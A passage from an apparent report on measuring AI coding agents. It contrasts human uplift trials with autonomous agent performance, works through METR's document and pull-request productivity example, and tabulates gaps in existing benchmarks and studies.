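In a talk described by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR contrasts measuring what agents complete alone with what happens when programmers can use them. Neither result can be worked out from the other. Suppose an engineer makes 10 acceptable changes a month without AI and 30 with it. If the agent alone would make 28, the company could nearly do without the engineer. If it would make only two, because the rest depended on the engineer's corrections, the company needs the engineer more than before. A trial that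 compares engineers with and without AI would show output tripling in both cases.

A poor result can also mislead, by hiding what an agent can do alone. The programmers METR studied in 2025 were slower with AI, although an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of similar changes by itself. It typically left out documentation or tests and broke the projects' style rules. Even when an agent gets most of a job right, supervising it can take a programmer longer than doing the job without it.

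Measures of how much AI helps also depend on which work people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour. The work the engineer used to do in a day, four documents and 0.8 pull requests, now takes 4.8 hours, a gain of 67%. The work the engineer now does in a day, four documents and four pull requests, would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%.

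The gain in value lies somewhere between the two. METR assumes for the example that value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, which makes the gain 124%. In general,

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. A team that builds many such things can report an enormous speed-up while its product hardly improves. METR (2026) has since surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, though the answers are still people's own estimates. A test of replacement avoids much of this difficulty by giving both sides the same requests.

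### How the existing evidence compares

No existing study meets all the requirements. Transformer lists some of the gaps that METR acknowledges in its own tasks. A program has to be able to score the tasks, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else.

| Evidence | Engineers do the same work | Agent builds on its own earlier work | Requests change | Guard against contamination | Quality check | Continues after delivery |
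|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-change benchmarks | No, only reference fixes | No | No | Weak in SWE-bench, stronger in FrontierCode | Hidden tests, sometimes with graded review | No |
| METR's time horizons | Yes for many tasks, mostly newcomers | Within one task | No | Most tasks are private | Mostly automatic scoring | No |
| MirrorCode's rebuilt programs | No, only estimated times | Within one task | No | Partial | Hidden tests | No |
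| Chains of changes | No | Yes | Yes, by script | Varies | Hidden tests, some measures of code quality | Further requests, but no users |
| Large company projects | No, only estimated times | Yes | In some | Little | The company's own tests and reviews | In some, including Bun |
| METR's 2025 trial and its repeat | Yes, but no agent works alone | No | No | Real tasks from current work | The projects' ordinary review | No |
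| METR's November 2026 pilot | Yes, always with AI | No | No | No special guard needed to compare people's progress with two models | Running time of the program | No |

Having engineers work through a chain of changes would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence for much less than $3.5 million. If each of SlopCodeBench's 196 checkpoints took an engineer a day, one complete human attempt would cost about $140,000 at the same pay. The engineers would have to build on their own first designs, as the agents did, and reviewers could compare an engineer's and an agent's version of the same program without knowing which was which.
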